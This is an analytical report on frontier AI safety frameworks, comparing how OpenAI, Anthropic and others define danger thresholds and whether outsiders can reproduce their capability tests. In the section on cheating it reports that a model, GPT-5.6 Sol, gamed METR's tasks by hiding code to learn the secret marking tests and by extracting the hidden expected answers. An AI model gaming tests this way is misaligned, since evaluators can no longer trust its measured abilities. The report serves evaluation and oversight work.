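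Adding safeguards as a precaution helps most, because it limits the damage from a mistaken rating whatever caused the mistake. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, but still released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5. If that conclusion is wrong, the safeguards are still in place. Anthropic also had less to gain from a low rating, since it was going to use the safeguards anyway.

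A developer can add safeguards as a precaution only when suitable ones exist. OpenAI kept its High safeguards for biology on Astra, but it couldn't have added Critical ones as a precaution because it was still deciding what they should be.

Outside testing supports a developer's rating less than an announcement naming the testers might suggest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the model's pre-release testers, and the system card describes external findings as consistent with Anthropic's verdict on AI research. METR (2026) reports having ten business days of access to the model and using five tasks. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It did not set out to verify any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR took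 no payment and approved the final summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the text first.

Ten days is enough for an outsider to catch a gross error, but probably not to overturn a low rating. That would require getting better performance from the model than its developer did over a much longer period.

Testers may also need the developer's own results. METR normally estimates the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated so often during testing that METR had to discard the results of several of the most informative long tasks. According to METR (2026), the remaining data gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a range from 13 hours (less than two working days) to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR did not consider this a robust measurement.

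METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was sensible, and METR was probably right, but its conclusion depended partly on OpenAI's own evidence. The trend is also least useful when a model jumps ahead of it, as Astra did a few months later in the AISI hacking test that the institute had expected no model to pass in 2026.

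## Do the same levels mean the same thing at different companies?

In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in AI self-improvement. Two months earlier, Anthropic had judged Claude Opus 5.5 to be below its own threshold for AI research. Two equally capable models could get these two ratings, because the companies' thresholds differ. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it is comparable to a very good assistant, while Anthropic's threshold requires that it could replace the company's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

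The table summarises five companies' thresholds, with italics for the words that leave most to the reader's judgement. The OpenAI entries come from its April 2025 framework, and the Anthropic entries from the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe their 2025 frameworks, which METR lists in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

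| Level | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives *novices* *meaningful* help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Removes *bottlenecks* to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on *reasonably hardened* targets, or the discovery and use of *operationally relevant* flaws | Helps as much as giving every researcher a *highly performant* mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 |
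| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an *expert* to develop a *highly dangerous* new threat, or makes a regulated or new one without human help | Exploits unknown flaws of every severity in *many hardened* critical systems without human help, or carries out *novel* attacks on *hardened* targets from a broad goal | Is a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months |
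| Anthropic, CB-1 | *Significantly* helps people with *basic* technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons with *serious potential* for catastrophe | None in this policy | None |
| Anthropic, CB-2 and AI research threshold | *Functionally substitutes* for scarce experts in developing a new weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19 | None in this policy | Could replace all research staff at *competitive* cost, or AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a *substantial* cause |
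| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Levels | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a *severe* scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a *severe* scale | Has *substantially* accelerated AI progress, or could automate any of Google's AI research teams at *comparable* cost |
| Meta, High and Critical | Gives *significant uplift* towards a listed disaster (High) or *uniquely enables* one (Critical) | The same, with a different list of disasters | None |
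| xAI | With safeguards on, answers at least 1 in 20 *restricted* requests | The same | None |

Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds for its early-warning tests below its Critical Capability Levels, so a model can trigger an alert without reaching a level. On the same evidence, OpenAI might rate a model High as a precaution. A count of high ratings across the industry would then include OpenAI's model but not Google's.

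xAI's figure isn't really a capability threshold, because it measures how often the model refuses. A very dangerous model that refuses reliably would pass, and a harmless one that answers everything would fail.

### What the words leave open

OpenAI and Anthropic both worry about people with little training, but they define this group slightly differently. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic describes people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A physics graduate who has never worked in a biology laboratory fits Anthropic's description, but arguably not OpenAI's. If a model helped biology graduates but not physics graduates, the two companies could reasonably disagree about what that showed.

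"Meaningful" is even harder to interpret. Suppose that 5% of novices complete a laboratory task with the tools available in 2021, and 10% complete it with the model. One reader could call the improvement meaningful because the success rate doubled, while another could disagree because 90% still failed. OpenAI gives no figure that would settle the disagreement.

OpenAI measures its models against a 2021 baseline, so it counts all the help that models have added since then. If a company instead compared each new model with the one before it, every step might look small even as the total grew large.

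OpenAI's and Anthropic's upper biology levels concern different kinds of help. OpenAI's Critical covers a model that enables an expert to do something new and terrible. Anthropic's CB-2 covers a model that can take the place of a leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred, on a team that already has millions of dollars and recent PhDs. A model that made such a specialist much more dangerous but was little use without the specialist could be Critical at OpenAI and below CB-2 at Anthropic. A model that made a known, regulated pathogen entirely on its own could also be Critical but below CB-2, because CB-2 covers only new weapons.

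The consequences of reaching the top level differ even more than the definitions. OpenAI must halt further development at Critical until it has specified suitable safeguards. At CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses, and to share policy recommendations with governments. OpenAI would therefore lose much more than Anthropic by admitting that a model had reached the top level.

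For AI research, OpenAI and Anthropic at least both measure the speed of progress. OpenAI's Critical level requires progress at five times the 2024 pace, or a superhuman research agent. Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling of the pace, or a model that could replace its researchers. If automation tripled the pace, it would probably cross Anthropic's threshold but might not cross OpenAI's.

Anthropic's doubling is more demanding than it sounds. Its example is a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve this.

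Anthropic also excludes cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose research would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, but AI tools kept it at the old pace. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed. OpenAI could still rate the model High, because that level depends on how much the model helps.

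OpenAI itself uses nearly the same definitions for different scales of harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, repeats the main framework's High and Critical wording for biology almost exactly, along with the Critical wording for cybersecurity. But it covers harms starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, far below the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in the main framework. If OpenAI had based its thresholds on the harm it wanted to prevent, including smaller harms should have led to lower thresholds. OpenAI could reply that it places the thresholds where a model starts to add serious danger of any size. That would be reasonable, but outsiders could then learn little from a rating about the scale of disaster OpenAI has in mind.

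### One model under five frameworks

Suppose a developer gives its new model 20 well-protected software products to attack. Working alone, the model finds unknown flaws in five of them and builds a working attack for each. It is no help with weapons or AI research.

OpenAI would have to rate this model at least High in cybersecurity and apply its High safeguards, since the model automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. The model might also be Critical, depending on whether five products are "many", whether they are "critical systems", and whether they are "hardened" or only "reasonably hardened", OpenAI's phrase for High. OpenAI doesn't explain how much protection separates the two. Two careful members of its advisory group could disagree on that point alone, and the resulting rating would determine whether development had to stop.

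Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would not give the model a cybersecurity rating. Anthropic covers cyber offence in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document with its own tiers that the company published to comply with California law. The main policy could still apply indirectly if Anthropic relied heavily on the model and gave it wide access to sensitive systems. The company would then have to consider whether the model could carry out sabotage that made a later catastrophe much more likely.

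No threshold in Anthropic's main policy appears to have required the company to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. The decision may be stronger evidence of Anthropic's beliefs because the company made it freely, but Anthropic could also have reversed it without breaking that policy.

Google DeepMind's verdict would depend on how much harm it expected the model to add. That harm might be small if the makers of the five products could fix them within days, but severe if hospitals or power stations used the products and rarely installed updates. The model could set off an alert in either case, but would reach the Critical Capability Level only if Google judged the extra harm severe enough. Google would then need a written safety argument before release.

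One disaster on Meta's list is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of serious unknown flaws in popular, well-defended software before defenders can fix them. Meta would stop development if the model uniquely enabled this and the company couldn't reduce the risk. If the model only gave significant help, Meta would withhold it until safeguards had reduced the risk. The word "uniquely" makes the rating depend on other companies' models. Once a rival sells a model with the same abilities, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables the disaster, even though it is as dangerous as before.

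xAI would count how often the model, with its safeguards on, answered restricted requests. The five successful attacks wouldn't affect the result.

The same model could therefore halt development at one company and receive no cybersecurity rating at another. When two developers publish different ratings, outsiders can't assume that their models differ. They also can't assume that two models rated "Critical" are alike, because OpenAI bases that rating on what a model can do, while Meta bases it on whether the model makes a particular disaster possible.

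### Definitions that move

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had four levels, from low to critical. In April 2025 the company kept only High and Critical and attached safeguards to each. It also adopted five criteria for deciding which dangers to track, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

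OpenAI explained that it was releasing better models more often and needed tests it could run at that pace. It made AI self-improvement a tracked category of its own and demoted some related abilities, such as copying itself and resisting shutdown, to research topics. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the tracked categories. Persuasion has since returned in OpenAI's legal framework as "harmful manipulation", but the framework treats it as exploratory and has no developed tiers for it. OpenAI argues there that monitoring after release suits this danger better than testing beforehand.

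The most controversial change was OpenAI's statement that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the change to commercial pressure and noted that critics had already accused the company of lowering its standards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make a race to the bottom less likely, but each company would judge for itself whose safeguards were stronger, so two companies could both weaken theirs while each believed it was still ahead.

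Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. It now commits to delays mainly when it has a clear lead in highly capable models or strong evidence that all its competitors in that class have good safeguards.

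Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company stopped and careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admits that this situation hasn't yet arisen. Transformer headlined its article on the rewrite "The end of voluntary pauses". The obvious objection is that a pledge is most valuable when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one before finding out how hard that would be.

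Anthropic added some protection against abuse of the argument that other developers' models are equally dangerous. It promises to acknowledge when its own models pose serious risks, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report that contains it.

The thresholds have also changed. Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold described a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached it, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy dropped this threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic still reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, as it did under the old threshold,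 but outsiders lost the warning that the lower threshold would have given. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds.

It then revised the remaining AI research threshold in April and again in July, and conceded that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

In May it also rewrote CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's earlier wording, the threshold used to cover models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The new wording lowers the damage to a level comparable with COVID-19, but raises the help required from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute". This makes the threshold easier to cross for some models and harder for others. A model that could stand in for a specialist in making a COVID-scale weapon would cross only the new threshold, while one that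 greatly helped a team make something far worse, but couldn't replace its specialist, would cross only the old one.

Anthropic says the change better tracks the threat it is concerned about, which may well be true. But it judged Opus 5.5 to be below CB-2 partly because the model's weaknesses limited how well it could substitute for scarce experts. That is a good reason under the May wording, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the model would have been below CB-2 under the February wording.

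By comparison, OpenAI's reluctance to finish rewriting its own framework has let outsiders compare the ratings it gave its models in 2025 with those from 2026, because the April 2025 wording applied to both. The old definitions may be poor, though. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that much of the framework still dated from 2023 and that models were now reaching its thresholds.

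Comparing companies may become harder. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it wants structured arguments about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, before it continues any major training run with reinforcement learning. Anthropic already prefers such arguments to fixed lists of controls. An argument can fit a particular model better than a list can, but it is harder to compare with another company's. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

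### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed comparison so far. It graded twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is in charge. The researchers published a justification for each of the 780 scores, with quotations from the company's framework.

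Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

Copying each other's best practices would help companies least with setting thresholds. A company that adopted all of them would score only 28% in risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable and turning that into thresholds, against a median of 17%. In governance, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would tolerate, and most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a way to measure them.

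Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies made almost no commitment to look for dangers outside their existing categories. Many hedged important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider". Some frameworks had become weaker between versions, and without an explanation from the company, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was making a sensible correction or backing away from its commitments. The researchers concluded that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way to hold companies to account.

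The researchers acknowledge that the scores have limits. They graded documents, so a score can overstate or understate what a company actually does. They focused more on whether a commitment was present than on whether it was any good, and the scoring involved judgement. It is also debatable whether a young industry should be able to meet standards that nuclear engineers developed over decades of accidents, though the 51% figure partly avoids this problem because it compares companies only with each other. The study came out before Anthropic replaced its policy, so the top score belongs to a document that is no longer in force.

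### Attempts at a common scale

The companies agree far more on which risks matter than on what level of risk is too high. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, reports that every member firm has published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It adds that it can be challenging to set thresholds for these threats and to test whether models have reached those thresholds.

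The European Union's code of practice goes a little further by requiring companies that sign it to assess the same four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also define tiers for each danger, but as METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) explains, the code doesn't prescribe the tiers, so each company can define them differently.

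METR's draft illustrates a more precise definition with a sample cyber tier. A model reaches it if, with good elicitation, it can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. These thresholds leave little room for argument, and if readers disagreed about which challenges to use or who counts as an expert, an outsider could see exactly where they disagreed. Developers are free to choose a different definition.

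In late 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies adopt common capability thresholds and show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which the company called its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

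Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges, even though it is a number rather than a word such as "meaningful". One reason is that models split text into pieces differently. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of one in a hundred. The first treats the word as a single piece, so its perplexity on that word is 100, while the second splits it into two pieces, each with a probability of one in ten, so its perplexity is 10. Companies could correct for this by measuring per letter, but they would also need to agree on a text that none of their models had seen in training.

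InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says that perplexity also misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, and that OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, which others can't verify. Perplexity measures general ability, so two models could predict text equally well even if only one had learned to attack a browser. Companies might use shared perplexity thresholds to decide when to look harder for dangers, but they would still need thresholds for the dangers themselves.

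A reasonable argument for letting the definitions vary for now is that nobody yet knows which measures track danger best, and the mistakes in a common standard would spread to every company. OpenAI has already retired two of its tests for Critical in biology. If the whole industry had adopted them, every company would have been relying on the same weak evidence. Anthropic changed its AI research threshold twice within six months of introducing it. Those changes would have taken much longer if several competitors and a regulator had needed to agree.

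People can learn from companies' different definitions only if they can compare the resulting ratings. Each company now applies its own definitions to its own models, so when two ratings differ, nobody can tell whether the model or the definition is the cause. Companies could fix this and keep their own thresholds by also reporting how their models rate on each other's. For example, OpenAI could state whether it thinks Astra has reached CB-2, and Anthropic could state whether Opus 5.5 would count as High in cybersecurity.

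## Could an outsider repeat the test and get the same rating?

An outsider who accepts OpenAI's definition of High in biology, and wants to check only whether GPT-6 Astra meets it, could most obviously rerun OpenAI's four tests. They would need the same questions, the same version of the model, a helpful-only version, and the same harness, meaning the software, tools and limits within which the model runs during a test. They would also need the same time and token budgets (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), the same scoring rule, the same human results for comparison, and the same threshold.

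OpenAI published some of this in Astra's system card:

| What a repeat needs | What OpenAI published for the four High tests in biology |
|---|---|
| Questions | Number and type for each test, but two of the four sets have never been public |
| Model version | The model's name |
| Helpful-only model | Nothing the public can use, though SecureBio received a copy for its own tests |
| Harness | A general statement that OpenAI tried various prompts and supporting software |
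| Time and token budget | Running costs estimated by simulation, with a warning that real ones may differ a lot |
| Scoring rule | How refusals count, but little about who or what marks written answers |
| Human comparison | The experts' scores, and for three of the tests how many experts took part |
| Threshold | A figure for each test, but no rule for combining the four results |

This is enough to follow OpenAI's reasoning but not to rerun the tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that even a very detailed report may not let outsiders repeat a test, because the developer may have used a private version of the model, private software or private questions.

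Even minor settings can change a score. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) gives the example of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Changing it from "max" to "high" can change the result, and developers don't always report which setting they used.

### How to score a refusal

Astra's score of 63.33% on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test works out to 38 of the 60 questions. Counting refusals and partial answers as successes raises the score to 90.00%, or 54 questions. The threshold is 80%, or 48 questions, so whether Astra's score meets it depends on how those 16 answers are counted.

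Other scoring rules besides OpenAI's two are also reasonable. A tester could count about four of the 16 questions Astra refused as correct, because each question has four options and guessing would get about that many right. A tester could also leave the refusals out, as SecureBio does, and score Astra only on the 44 questions it answered.

| Treatment of the 16 answers | Astra's score | Above 80%? |
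|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 63% (38 of 60) | No |
| Random guesses | 70% (42 of 60) | No |
| Left out | 86% (38 of 44) | Yes |
| Successes | 90% (54 of 60) | Yes |

To reach the threshold, Astra would have had to know the answers to 10 of the 16 questions it refused. Leaving those questions out of the score is reasonable only if they are no harder than the rest, but they may be harder if the model refuses the most specialised ones. Testing a helpful-only version of Astra on them could settle whether it reaches the threshold.

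OpenAI's rule is the cautious one, because it can only raise a rating. But it makes the test a poor guide to progress, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI says Astra refused notably more than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes the large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability.

On SecureBio's virology questions, how refusals were scored made no difference to the verdict. Astra scored 55.78% when refusals counted as failures, 63.11% when they counted as successes, and 57.8% in SecureBio's own test, which excluded them. All three scores are far above the 31% threshold.

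The format of the questions matters more. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) looked at how OpenAI had used an early version of the same virology test on two older models, o1 and o3. OpenAI asked the models to pick one correct answer, and both scored 59%. When SecureBio later gave them a harder version, which required picking every correct statement and no wrong ones, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

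Human comparisons have the same problem. The 31% threshold comes from 36 virologists who took the harder version, so a developer that compared an easy-format score with it would make its model look more dangerous than it is. Thresholds based on small groups of experts are also unreliable. For its test on unpublished lab protocols, OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of 12 scientists, roughly the score of the third best. Replacing two or three of the scientists could easily have moved the threshold by several points.

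### One model in two harnesses

A model's score can depend heavily on the harness used to test it. ARC-AGI-3, which isn't a danger rating, is a set of puzzle games without instructions. A model must work out the rules and the goal, then win in about as few moves as people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same games.

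In the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. These features raised Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort.

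OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). When Astra came out, many people compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The technology news site TNW did too, and later corrected the comparison in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In the standard harness, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol, so the improvement was real but smaller than the popular comparison suggested.

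Which harness a tester should use depends on the purpose of the test, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments and the European Union. Testers should always mark answers in the same way. They should also keep prompts and settings the same to compare how models respond to them, but may need to tailor these to each model to find out the most it can do.

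A danger rating is about the most a model can do, since an attacker will use whatever harness works best. Developers therefore have a good reason to test with their own harness. But if they don't share it, outsiders who get a lower score can't tell whether the developer exaggerated or their own tools were worse. This is partly why the disagreement between OpenAI and Irregular over Astra's hacking ability is hard to resolve.

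Repeating a test can also be expensive. One ARC-AGI-3 run with Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the harness and the reasoning effort. Running all 12 combinations that ARC Prize reported would cost about $360,000.

### When the model cheats

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It isn't a danger rating, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) adds that it isn't how long a model can keep working.

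METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depends on how it treats cheating. Sol sometimes exploited faults in the test or broke the rules of the task. In one case it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret marking tests contained, and in another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures reliable.

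A few attempts can have such a large effect because METR has few long tasks. The Decoder reported that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take a person 16 hours or more.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense in a test of whether a model can do the work it was given. But breaking into the marking system takes skill, so someone testing for hacking ability might count the same attempt as a success.

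An outsider might not find the same rate of cheating. METR believes the rate depends partly on the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. METR also had access to Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A tester who saw only the finished code would probably miss some of the cheating and give the model credit for those tasks.

### Tests that wear out

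Outsiders sometimes learn little from repeating an old test. If its questions have been published, they may be in the training data of newer models, which can then answer from memory. Testers call this contamination, and OpenAI suspects it affected Astra's perfect score on known browser flaws. A test can also become saturated, meaning that leading models score too well for it to distinguish between them.

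Developers retire a test once their models score near the maximum, which makes older ratings harder to check against newer ones. OpenAI has retired both of the hacking tests it used to assess the High level for this reason. An outsider comparing Astra with OpenAI's first High-rated model couldn't learn much from the tests behind that first rating.

An outsider who repeats a test exactly can also repeat its mistakes. In OpenAI's retired protein-binding test, the name of a setting contained the phrase "single_true", which revealed part of the answer. A model could infer from this that exactly one of the five candidates would bind and, by picking one at random, be right about 20% of the time, against a threshold of 30%.

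An outsider who had copied this set-up exactly would have reproduced the leak too, and might have taken matching scores as confirmation of OpenAI's results. OpenAI found the problem by reading records of what its models had done. Outsiders would need to see at least a sample of those records to find such faults.

The marking can be wrong as well. OpenAI uses a public test called SEC-bench Pro, in which a model looks for 183 known flaws in browser components. OpenAI found that the public marking program couldn't reliably identify which flaw had caused a crash, so it had another AI agent check. It reported the problem to the test's maintainers, but anyone who uses the old program may get different scores from OpenAI's. OpenAI also corrected Astra's results on a medical test 19 days after release because it had configured the test wrongly. Outsiders who could run the same tests might catch such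 errors sooner.

Tests are also harder to repeat because models change. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that a proper repeat requires lasting access to the same version of a model, even after the developer has replaced it. OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it first released.

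### Better reports

McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and other organisations. Its checklist of 28 criteria covers the threat a test relates to, how testers built and scored the test, how they elicited the model's best performance, the results, the comparison with human performance, and the conclusions. The criteria assess the report rather than the test, so a developer could score well by clearly describing a bad test.

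Reed and colleagues used the checklist to examine the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. For their best-reported tests, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. Of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, 16 were partly met by at least one company, so each could have improved a good deal by copying the others.

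None of the three system cards included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of what results would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed cards of the time, so reporting across the industry was probably worse. They thought reporting was improving. Astra's card supports this in one respect, because OpenAI now publishes an indicative threshold for each of its biology tests.

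But thresholds for individual tests don't determine the rating. Astra passed three of the four thresholds for High, and OpenAI doesn't say whether two would have been enough, so an outsider could reproduce all four scores exactly and still reach a different rating.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should make developers publish the assumptions that connect test results to conclusions about danger. For a model that already exists, they list three: that the developer has thought of every relevant threat, that a model which fails the stand-in task would also fail the dangerous one, and that testers brought out the model's full ability. Outside experts would review the developer's reasons for believing each assumption.

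OpenAI already gives such a reason for one test, which asks the model to predict how mutations affect a human protein after showing it the results for about half of them. OpenAI argues that this is easier than designing something new, so a model that does badly probably can't do the harder task either. Outsiders could dispute this without seeing the data, for instance by arguing that an expert might use specialist software for the prediction step.

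Barnett and Thiergart want much more than disclosure. They would halt development of high-risk systems unless reviewers judged the assumptions very likely to be true, and they concede that developers can't currently justify many of them. Strictly applied, this would stop a lot of AI development, which they may consider the right result. Someone could oppose the halt and still support publishing the assumptions.

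In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR doubts that checking companies' claims should come first. She finds what companies say about the risk of people losing control of AI too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather companies and outside investigators produce and publish far more evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators too. She admits that METR didn't fully do this in its own report on the Hugging Face break-in, which described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

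### Why not publish everything?

Publishing a good set of questions and answers about failed virus experiments could help the people that biology tests are meant to guard against. Details of how testers elicited a model's capabilities might show attackers how to get past its refusals. Publication can also spoil a test, because developers may then train on it, deliberately or by accident.

I find this convincing for dangerous questions and for helpful-only models, but not for most of the other gaps. An attacker learns almost nothing from the number of runs, the reasoning effort, the token budget or how a developer marks answers. Secrecy also doesn't keep a test useful forever. OpenAI never published its tacit-knowledge questions, yet it thinks its models may have saturated them.

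Developers can safely reveal some of the rest. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example question with the most sensitive parts removed, such as the name of the pathogen. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give hazardous details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include its statement in the system card. Readers would still have to trust that body, but it would have less reason than the developer to overlook a weak test.

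A developer could also let outsiders run the tests in confidence. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access:

- AL1: testers can question the model and read its answers, and receive little other information.
- AL2: they also get limited access to the model's internal workings and substantial information about it.
- AL3: they get full access, including the ability to train the model further.

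To limit leaks, developers could use temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and records of which files testers open, as other industries do. They could also use secure enclaves, protected computing environments that let testers work with a model without taking a copy, but these are still cumbersome. Testers also need enough time, and Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and another tester, Apollo, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

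How much access outsiders need depends on what they want to check. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits with different amounts of access, data and computing power. Extra data and computing power helped more than deeper access when the auditor was estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people. Deeper access was decisive when the auditor was detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Both experiments used small models built for the purpose, so the results may not hold for a model like Astra. If they do, ordinary access and many questions may be enough to repeat a score, but not to catch a developer that tampers with the answers.

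Another solution is for an outside body to write a test, keep the questions secret, and run it on every company's models with the same marking rule. SecureBio's virology test partly does this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported results on it in 2025, but they used different versions, so outsiders couldn't compare the scores directly. A secret test also becomes less secret each time somebody uses it. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the questions pass through them, so the testers have to either trust the developer not to keep a copy or regularly write new questions.

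NTI's group is working on a shared reporting template and a list of the conditions that testers must hold constant for their results to be comparable. That should help outsiders read system cards, but the group can't repeat the tests behind them, because its members may discuss only information that is already public and may not exchange exact prompts or unpublished questions.

Developers also attach conditions to the access they give. Goyal and colleagues describe how three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The researchers could examine only seven questions agreed in advance, they couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

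METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR understood that the staff were checking only for confidential information, and it says it changed none of its conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

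## Who certifies a rating today, and what follows if it is wrong?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to certify capability ratings. A certifier would need a published standard for how dangerous a model must be to count as High or Critical, but each developer still writes its own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists a programme for accrediting auditors among the things the industry has yet to create.

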